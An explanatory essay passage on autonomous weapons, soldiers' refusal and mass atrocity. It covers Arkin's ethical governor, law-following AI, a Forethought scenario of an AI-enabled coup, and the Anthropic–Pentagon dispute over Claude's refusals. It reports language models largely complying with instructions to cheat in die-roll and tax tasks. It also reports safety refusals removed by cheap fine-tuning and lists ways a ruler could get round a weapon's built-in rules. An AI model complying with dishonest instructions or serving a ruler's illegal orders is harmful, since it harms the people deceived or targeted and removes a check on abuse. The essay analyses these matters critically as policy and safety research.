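The Israeli military denied much of this, saying it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had approved for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

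The officers spoke anonymously, and the military has reasons to defend its conduct, so outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. On either account, people approved the targets and carried out the strikes, so the system was not an autonomous weapon. The claims alone do not show which strikes were unlawful.

One of the officers said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. He and his colleagues had lost people on 7 October, and he said the machine "did it coldly", which made the work easier. This is close to the benefit Arkin expects. But if the officers' account is accurate, the death toll depended largely on the error rate and the number of civilian deaths that somebody else had chosen to accept. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

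The disagreement over the 20 seconds also matters for refusal. An analyst who examines the evidence independently can reject a target, but has almost no basis for objecting after checking only that the target is a man. Even a weapon that is not fully autonomous can replace human judgement if the people who approve its targets have no time to judge.

### Does anything important disappear with the soldier?

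Heller gives several reasons to think that soldiers' humanity protects civilians less than critics suppose. One is that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. He draws this from figures like those of the Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killing worldwide and listed 20 places where perpetrators were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

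The historical evidence mostly supports Heller's view that soldiers rarely disobey, although a list of killings cannot show how often they do, because it leaves out the killings that refusal prevented. If disobedience is rare, little is lost by replacing soldiers with obedient machines, but those machines are no improvement over soldiers who obey. The improvement Heller describes comes from a different design, a machine programmed never to attack people it identifies as civilians.

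He also argues that the critics have an old-fashioned picture of war. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet or a soldier firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away has no chance to look a victim in the eye and relent. He adds that training has made soldiers much more willing to fire even face to face, citing a firing rate of 90% for American troops in Vietnam. He is right that autonomy would change little for people whom bombs already kill from a distance, but it would change much more in killings like those by Battalion 101, whose men had to face their victims. If machines took over that work, organisers would no longer need to protect the killers from their own disgust.

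Heller's stronger reply is that human judgement in combat is poor. Stress, anger, tiredness and bias distort what soldiers see, and he reports an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Another estimate, for Afghanistan alone, is 50%. Compassion does not protect a farmer if a soldier mistakes him for a fighter. If machines identified people more reliably, they might save many more civilians than soldiers have saved by refusing to kill.

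*Robots and Respect* questions how soon that could happen, since a machine would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and in some places men who are not fighters carry guns as a matter of honour. More importantly, better identification could reduce accidental deaths without preventing mass atrocities, because a controller who wants civilians dead can use it to find them.

Heller also expects the people who program and activate autonomous weapons to be calmer than soldiers, because they work away from the battlefield and have more time. This should reduce rash decisions. But calm and time would not have prevented Yezhov's quotas, which officials drew up in offices over several weeks.

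### Records and responsibility

Defenders of autonomous weapons can also argue that machines would make atrocities harder to hide. Heyns partly agrees, because engineers can program a robot to leave a digital trail, which may allow closer scrutiny than soldiers usually receive. He suggests that states could require robots to carry recording devices and review all the footage whenever a robot kills someone.

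Footage would have exposed the planted weapons and cover stories of the Australian patrols in Afghanistan, and it would have made My Lai much harder to present as a battle.

The benefit depends on who keeps the records and what they want. Generals who don't know about a crime can learn of it from a recording, and some would act on it. A government that ordered the crime can hide or delete the recording. The NKVD recorded its killings thoroughly because Moscow wanted to know whether the regions were meeting their quotas, and the records did not help the victims.

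Replacing soldiers with machines would also remove witnesses, such as the soldiers who spoke to Brereton's team. A log can show when a weapon fired and at what, but someone has to read it and care about the result.

Lawyers disagree about who would be responsible for a machine's crimes. Heyns fears a "responsibility vacuum", since programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians might each have a plausible reason to blame someone else. He notes that commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it, and that they may not understand a robot's programming well enough to be held liable.

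Heller thinks critics exaggerate this gap in criminal responsibility. Anyone who intentionally uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is guilty of it, just as he would be with a rifle. So is anyone who activates one knowing that a crime is virtually certain to follow. In his view, the gap matters only if it would be larger than the one that already exists with soldiers.

Heller is probably right about deliberate massacres, because somebody must have wanted the victims dead. Cases are harder when an officer chose loose settings for the weapon and claims he did not expect the deaths that followed. Heller would also hold people responsible for recklessness, which would cover some of these officers, but prosecutors would have to show what each one understood about the risk.

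### Russian crimes as an argument for autonomy

James Beldon, a Royal Air Force officer, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015, republished 2022) that machines able to apply the laws of war better than soldiers would be "warfare's best humanitarian hope". He draws on Arkin's research but notes that Arkin relies mainly on the proven failings of soldiers rather than on virtues that machines have yet to show.

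In a new introduction, written two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Beldon cites Russian war crimes as further evidence. He describes them as "commissioned, committed and largely denied" by people throughout the Russian military and political command. Because humans were responsible, he thinks armies should pursue autonomous systems that remove "the awfulness inherent in human nature".

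Beldon's description of the crimes undermines his conclusion. If people at every level of the command structure were involved, replacing the soldiers at the bottom would leave in place everyone who commissioned the crimes and denied them afterwards, and Russian commanders would control their side's machines. Beldon himself doubts that potential enemies are developing such systems "with those humanitarian principles in mind".

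His argument would be stronger if undisciplined soldiers had committed the crimes against their commanders' wishes, because the commanders could then have used machines to enforce restraint. Some crimes in Ukraine may fit that description, but Beldon does not describe the crimes that way.

Beldon's better argument is about protecting victims. Ukraine already used highly automated weapons, and he suggests that genuinely autonomous ones could help it defeat Russia and stop the killing of civilians. He also cites Caroline Kennedy, a professor who argues that armed drones in United Nations operations could deter genocide. Governments often decline to intervene against a mass killing because they don't want to lose soldiers. Some might intervene if they could send machines instead, and the lives saved would not appear in the table of routes to atrocity.

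### Leaders who need fewer people

Heyns points out that robots would also make it easier to start wars. People's aversion to being killed, to losing relatives and to killing others has always restrained governments to some degree, and robots would weaken all three restraints. More wars could kill more people in total even if each war killed fewer, as would happen if robots halved the deaths in each war but made wars more than twice as common.

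Heller, who rejects most objections to autonomous weapons, finds this one the most persuasive. He thinks critics understate it, because a weapon that kills fewer civilians also makes war easier for a democratic public to accept. But he adds that most new weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

More wars would probably mean more mass atrocities, since so many atrocities happen during or just after wars. However, a government with an army of machines would have less reason to attack civilians to save its own troops, though Heyns warns that enemies who cannot reach any of its soldiers may attack its civilians instead.

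In a statement introducing its first report on fully autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that autocrats could use them against their own people and that the machines could not show compassion for their victims. Heyns similarly expected that states might use them to suppress demonstrations and terrorise the public. *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes a joint report with Human Rights Watch that calls for a global treaty. The report was timed for the first UN General Assembly meeting on the weapons, in May 2025.

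Critics of autonomous weapons have since given a more general account of what autocrats would gain. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers have to fight for them and officials have to run the government, which spreads power through society. Machines could remove that limit in the following way:

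1. A military under pressure from a rival buys robots that replace its soldiers.
2. The head of state insists that they follow his orders. The developers train them to follow both him and the law, without settling which comes first.
3. He gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.
4. Strikes and civil disobedience fail, because machines can do the strikers' work.
5. He replaces even his closest allies, whose support he no longer needs.

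Forethought says that such a concentration of power could lead to atrocities even if the machines work perfectly, because a ruler could use them to cause the harm.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in a 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". The commentator Mike Magee quotes him as writing that autocracies are limited in their repression "by the need to have humans carry out their orders". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he lists swarms of fully autonomous weapons among the tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. His main concern about the weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button".

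Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence in ways that don't make them resemble their adversaries. The Decoder reports that his critics accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to limit competition, and point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Amodei's commercial interests are a reason to check his argument against other evidence, and the evidence from atrocities supports only part of it.

The need for people to carry out orders has done little to limit massacres of isolated victims, but more to limit those in crowded capitals. Machines could make refusal much less effective without replacing most of the army. In the earlier example, a regime needed 10,000 of its 12,000 men to clear its capital's streets, so it could tolerate 17% refusing. If machines did half the work, it would need only 5,000 men and could tolerate 58% refusing.

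That makes crowds the most likely place for obedient machines to change the outcome soon. Hunting for people in hiding is harder to automate because it involves searching houses, questioning neighbours and guarding captives. Forethought says its scenario depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025 and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. The autonomous weapons in use today are much more limited. Heller lists Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh among the places where armed forces have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode, and Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can attack without human intervention. It is unclear whether people were supervising those drones when they attacked.

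Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would again make a ruler depend on other people's cooperation. They are realistic only where courts and legislatures can still insist on them, and Forethought acknowledges that its analysis of remedies applies only to democracies. The governments most likely to order a massacre would be unlikely to adopt them.

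A ruler with an army of obedient machines would still depend on the people who build, repair and program them. These people could also refuse, and a small group of specialists might be harder to replace than a firing squad. But they would do most of their work long before any order to kill, and many would not know what the machines were for.

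## Whether machines can be made to refuse unlawful orders

Engineers can build a weapon that withholds fire when an order breaks a rule. It would be hard for such a weapon to tell fighters from civilians in a firefight, but most of the massacres described so far would have been easier to recognise, because the victims were prisoners, small children or people lying face down. The greater difficulty is keeping the rule in force when the person who wants the massacre also controls the software.

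### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin and two colleagues, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, described a prototype "ethical governor" in 2009. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine from running too fast. The governor is a separate piece of software between the part of the robot that plans attacks and the part that fires. It works as follows:

1. The planning software proposes an attack on a particular target.
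2. The governor collects what the robot's sensors and outside sources report about the target and its surroundings.
3. It compares the attack with a list of coded prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are an army's instructions on when to fire. If the attack breaks even one prohibition, the governor suppresses it.
4. It checks whether the robot's orders actually require the attack. If they don't, the robot holds its fire.
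5. It searches the available weapons, aiming points and firing positions for a combination that would not harm too many civilians for the value of the target. If there is none, it suppresses the attack.
6. If the attack passes every check, the governor releases the weapon.

The robot therefore holds its fire unless it has a positive reason to shoot. Arkin's team based one simulation on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, when American officers watching a gathering of suspected Taliban fighters from the air decided not to strike because the men were in a cemetery. The simulated aircraft found a similar gathering in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack.

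In Arkin's design, an operator can call off an attack at any time, but two people must authorise an attack that the governor has blocked, after the software has displayed the reason for the block. The system records the decision so that investigators can find out who made it.

Medina's men at My Lai had been told to expect only the enemy. A working governor that nobody had switched off would have been useful there if it had a rule against shooting infants, because that rule would have applied regardless of the briefing. A governor that relied on the briefing to decide who counted as an enemy would have allowed the robot to fire. The protection therefore depends on which facts the machine checks independently and which it takes from its commanders.

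The two-person override is a weaker safeguard against a planned massacre than against a rash one. Having to find a second person might stop an officer who has just lost men and wants revenge, but an officer carrying out a policy can choose a colleague who agrees with it.

### The legal case for machine refusal

Arkin treats refusal as a matter of engineering. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), argue that the law may eventually require it. Their reasoning has three steps:

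1. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges attackers to take precautions to spare civilians.
2. If a machine can verify targets and weigh the likely harm better than a person, using it becomes one of those precautions.
3. A commander who has to use the machine must also respect its refusals, because a check that he can ignore is not much of a precaution.

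National rules differ on which orders a soldier may refuse. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires an order to be compatible with human dignity and to serve a military purpose. They propose replacing these differing rules with a single set of "robot rules of engagement". Several independent systems would each make one calculation about an order, such as whether the target is still valid or whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate.

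They would also have the machine look for human flaws behind an order, such as revenge or self-preservation, and reject the order if it found one, even if the order was lawful. The law does not ask this of soldiers, who have no right to refuse a lawful order because their captain is angry. This check addresses orders given in passion. Yezhov's quotas showed no sign of rage, and a machine looking for emotion in them might have found only administrative zeal.

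Grimal and Pollard assume that future machines will be able to make decisions well enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious". They also cite the objection that a soldier must exercise agency and reason carefully about the situation to disobey an unlawful order. That may be true in difficult cases, but a duty to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders requires much less. For example, software can have a rule against shooting someone whose hands are tied without being conscious.

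Proponents of machines that refuse unlawful orders like to compare them to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which automatically corrects the pilot's mistake. They acknowledge that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. A weapon that wrongly refuses an order could similarly get soldiers killed, and even a very accurate one would often be wrong.

Suppose that an army gives 100,000 orders to attack in a war, of which 10 are manifestly unlawful, and that the machine judges 99% of orders correctly. It would block about 10 unlawful attacks and about 1,000 lawful ones:

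99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one refusal in a hundred would be justified, so officers would soon get used to overriding them. If a government later began ordering massacres, so that half of its orders were unlawful, 99% of refusals would be justified, but by then officers would have been overriding them for years. An army could reduce this problem by limiting refusal to flagrant cases, such as orders to kill captives or children, where mistakes should be rarer.

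### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues made a broader proposal that covers civilian work as well as weapons. They argue that developers should design AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on somebody's behalf, to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for demand them. They call an agent that would break the law out of loyalty to its user an "AI henchman". In their view, the law could impose duties on agents without treating them as persons who have rights.

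The proposal matters most for governments, whose orders usually pass through officials and soldiers who might object. O'Keefe and his colleagues want governments to use only law-following agents for their most sensitive work, so that automation does not remove this check.

A machine built to refuse unlawful orders has to be designed around a particular body of law. The Politburo approved Order No. 00447, the troikas passed formal sentences, and no Soviet court would have held that an NKVD officer was obliged to disobey. An agent designed to follow Soviet law as Soviet officials interpreted it would have carried out the executions. International law would have helped little in 1937, because prosecutors first charged anyone with crimes against humanity after the Second World War. Today an agent could follow the Rome Statute, which covers a government's attacks on its own civilians even in peacetime.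 But several of the most powerful states have not joined the treaty, and they might object to weapons that enforce it against them.

Machines that follow the law would protect people best where the law is good and a commander wants to break it, as with the prisoners whom Australian patrols allegedly killed in Afghanistan. They would protect people less from a government that can change the law or appoint the people who interpret it.

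### Holding back when the law permits force

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object even to autonomous weapons that follow the law perfectly. They accept for the sake of argument that such weapons might be more precise than soldiers and kill fewer civilians. But they argue that the laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets without requiring them. A soldier may decide not to shoot an enemy who is asleep or running away, even when shooting would be lawful. An autonomous weapon would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows.

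They argue that the freedom not to use this power is fundamental to human dignity and keeps some humanity in war. They conclude that the law should require "meaningful human control" over lethal weapons. They find some support for this in the general principles of the laws of war and more in human rights law.

The objection is mainly about the lives of enemy fighters, as an invented example shows. Suppose soldiers face 1,000 people who appear to be legitimate targets. They hold back from 100 and shoot the other 900, who turn out to be 720 fighters and 180 civilians. A machine facing another 1,000 apparent targets shoots them all, and they turn out to be 950 fighters and 50 civilians.

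| | People shot | Civilians | Fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 900 | 180 | 720 |
| Machine | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The machine spares 130 civilians and kills 230 more fighters. Anyone who cares mainly about civilians will prefer the machine, so Shany and Shereshevsky must also argue that human choice is valuable in itself.

An army could also program a weapon to use less force than the law allows, for example by never attacking someone who is retreating. That would spare some fighters, but through a general rule set in advance rather than a decision by someone looking at a particular person.

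The laws of war never permit the deliberate killing of civilians or prisoners, so the main argument does not cover mass atrocity. A person's freedom to hold back matters when an army claims that a deadly attack is legal. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If an army's lawyers approve such a figure, a law-abiding machine will apply it every time, but an analyst can still decide that a strike is not worth the deaths.

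### How often current AI systems comply

Researchers can already test whether AI systems refuse improper instructions, at least in small matters. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), describes a series of such experiments. In the basic task, participants report the result of a die roll and earn more for a higher number, so they have an incentive to lie.

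In some of the experiments, participants had a machine report for them and chose how it should behave. People who reported their own die rolls were honest about 95% of the time. Those who set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, were honest less than a fifth of the time. They could get a dishonest result without telling the machine to lie. Similarly, an officer who widens the definition of an enemy in a weapon's settings can cause unlawful killings without explicitly ordering them.

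In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and either a person or a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, carried them out. When the instructions called for outright cheating, fewer than half of the people fully complied, while the models usually did. The gap was similar in a second task, which involved reporting income for tax. The researchers then added warnings to the models' instructions. Warnings that explicitly forbade the particular kind of cheating worked best, but even these usually reduced compliance without eliminating it.

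The experiments give little support to the idea that machines will refuse where people would not, since people were the better safeguard, at least in this setting. But the models were general-purpose systems that companies had trained to be helpful, and newer ones may behave differently. The result also depends on what developers had trained the models to refuse. A company may work much harder to stop its model from helping someone build a bomb than to stop it from misreporting a die roll.

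The tests are even weaker evidence about weapons. No lives were at stake, so neither the people nor the models had the strongest reason to refuse. Many weapons would also not evaluate orders. Software that guides a drone to anything resembling a tank receives a search area and a type of target, not a description of a crime. And the models complied with participants' instructions that openly called for cheating, whereas organisers of massacres often use code words or false descriptions. A model that refuses to "shoot the villagers" might accept a list of coordinates and an instruction to clear the remaining hostile positions.

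A high refusal rate in a test would be weak evidence that a system would refuse unlawful orders, unless the test covered the version an army would use. Testers usually work with the model as the company sells it, which the customer may be able to change.

### Who controls the software

A human soldier's conscience belongs to him, and a government can influence it but not simply delete it. The person who orders an atrocity may be able to delete a machine's rule. He could get around the rule in several ways:

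1. He can have a technician remove or weaken it.
2. He can leave it in place and give the machine false information, for example by listing a village as an enemy barracks.
3. He can divide the task, so that one machine identifies people, another seals off the area, and a third destroys a building whose occupants it knows nothing about.
4. He can use a different machine that never had the rule.
5. He can use people.

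Removing a rule can be cheap. In 2023 the computer scientist Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents to further train GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on only ten harmful examples. They used a service that the developer offered to its customers, and afterwards the model answered many requests that it had previously refused. A government with its own copy of a model would face even fewer obstacles.

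Engineers can make tampering harder. They can build a weapon to run only software that carries a valid digital signature, and divide the power to sign among several people. This changes what a refusal can do. In a firing squad, the others make up for anyone who drops out. If every keyholder has to approve a change to the software, a single refusal blocks it. Suppose that there are *n* keyholders and that each has a chance *r* of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is:

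1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of Battalion 101 did not become killers. The table shows what refusal at those rates would achieve.

| Keyholders | Chance of blocking the change if 10% refuse | If 20% refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 36% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |

A level of refusal that did almost nothing to protect the Jews of Józefów could therefore be enough to stop a change to the software. The figures are optimistic, because keyholders would influence each other and a ruler would choose people he trusted. He could also dismiss anyone who refused, as Soviet leaders did with Salyn and Chinese leaders did with Xu. The arrangement works only if someone other than the ruler, such as a legislature or a court, appoints the keyholders.

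Requiring keyholders to approve changes to the rules would not slow an army down much in battle, because they would not have to approve individual attacks. It would not protect against false information, however. For that, the machine would have to check important facts with its own sensors and refuse when they contradict its instructions.

A supplier can also act as a keyholder. If a company trains the software and keeps control of how it behaves, a government has to persuade the company as well as its own officials. The American government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is an early test of how a powerful customer reacts to a supplier keeping that control.

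### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations broke down, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation allowed the department to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

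Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government under one of the laws. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found the designation invalid and an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

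The appeals court's reasoning bears directly on machines that refuse. According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic had objected that its terms of use prohibited an operation the department might carry out. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. The majority did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part, but the dissenting judge thought the law did.

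The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. The majority held that this did not matter because Anthropic's training of the model could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to it afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Supporters of law-following AI want developers to build in refusals during training, but on this reasoning a military customer may treat such a refusal as a defect.

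In this case, however, the department asked only for lawful uses, and no treaty specifically bans fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic was refusing something the government considered legal. In that respect, Anthropic was more like a soldier who holds back when he is permitted to shoot than one who refuses to shoot a prisoner. A court might take a different view of a model that refused only manifestly unlawful orders.

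The department's position also has a reasonable basis. Elected officials, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters for military decisions. A model that refuses a lawful request at the wrong moment could get soldiers killed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court relied on actual refusals, although Anthropic had later resolved those issues. But "all lawful uses" leaves the user to decide what is lawful, which is safe only if the user's lawyers are independent and the user listens to them.

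The department now says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. By mid-November 2026 Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, and the California ruling against the other designation still stood. Neither court ordered the department to keep buying from a supplier whose restrictions it rejects.

The most important fact for preventing atrocities may be that the department could do without Claude. A supplier's refusal can stop a government only if the government has no other supplier. Buying from several companies, as Forethought recommends, makes it easier to replace one that refuses. A law requiring every supplier to build in the same refusals would remove this problem, but only a legislature willing to restrain its own armed forces would pass it.

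### What states have agreed about human control

States could also create such a duty by treaty. For more than ten years they have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A group of government experts adopted its final report on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. The chair told delegates that the report included a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure that use of the weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, according to an unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. After objections from states including Russia and the United States, the group cut all mention of the weapons' design and development, ethical considerations,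 and whether the weapons are predictable and their actions traceable, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

The first of these omissions matters most for machine refusal, because a weapon can refuse an order only if someone designed it to. A rule about how armies use weapons does not require engineers to build in any prohibitions.

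Governments also interpret the human control requirement differently. Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide its own forms and methods of control. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. Austria wanted the agreed text to become the basis for negotiating a binding protocol.

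The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that this effort failed. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no binding requirement of human control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts will recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

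A majority of about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

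Even a binding requirement of human control would not by itself prevent an ordered massacre, because a weapon under perfect human control does whatever its controller wants. Machine refusal is a different safeguard, and it can conflict with human control, since a weapon that refuses its controller's order is at that moment outside his control.

Human control would still help if it kept enough people involved. When several operators have to examine and approve each target, some may refuse, and an organiser has to replace them. A government could also claim to have kept human control throughout if one officer launched a thousand drones at a district and supervised them on a screen, but only that officer would have had the chance to refuse.
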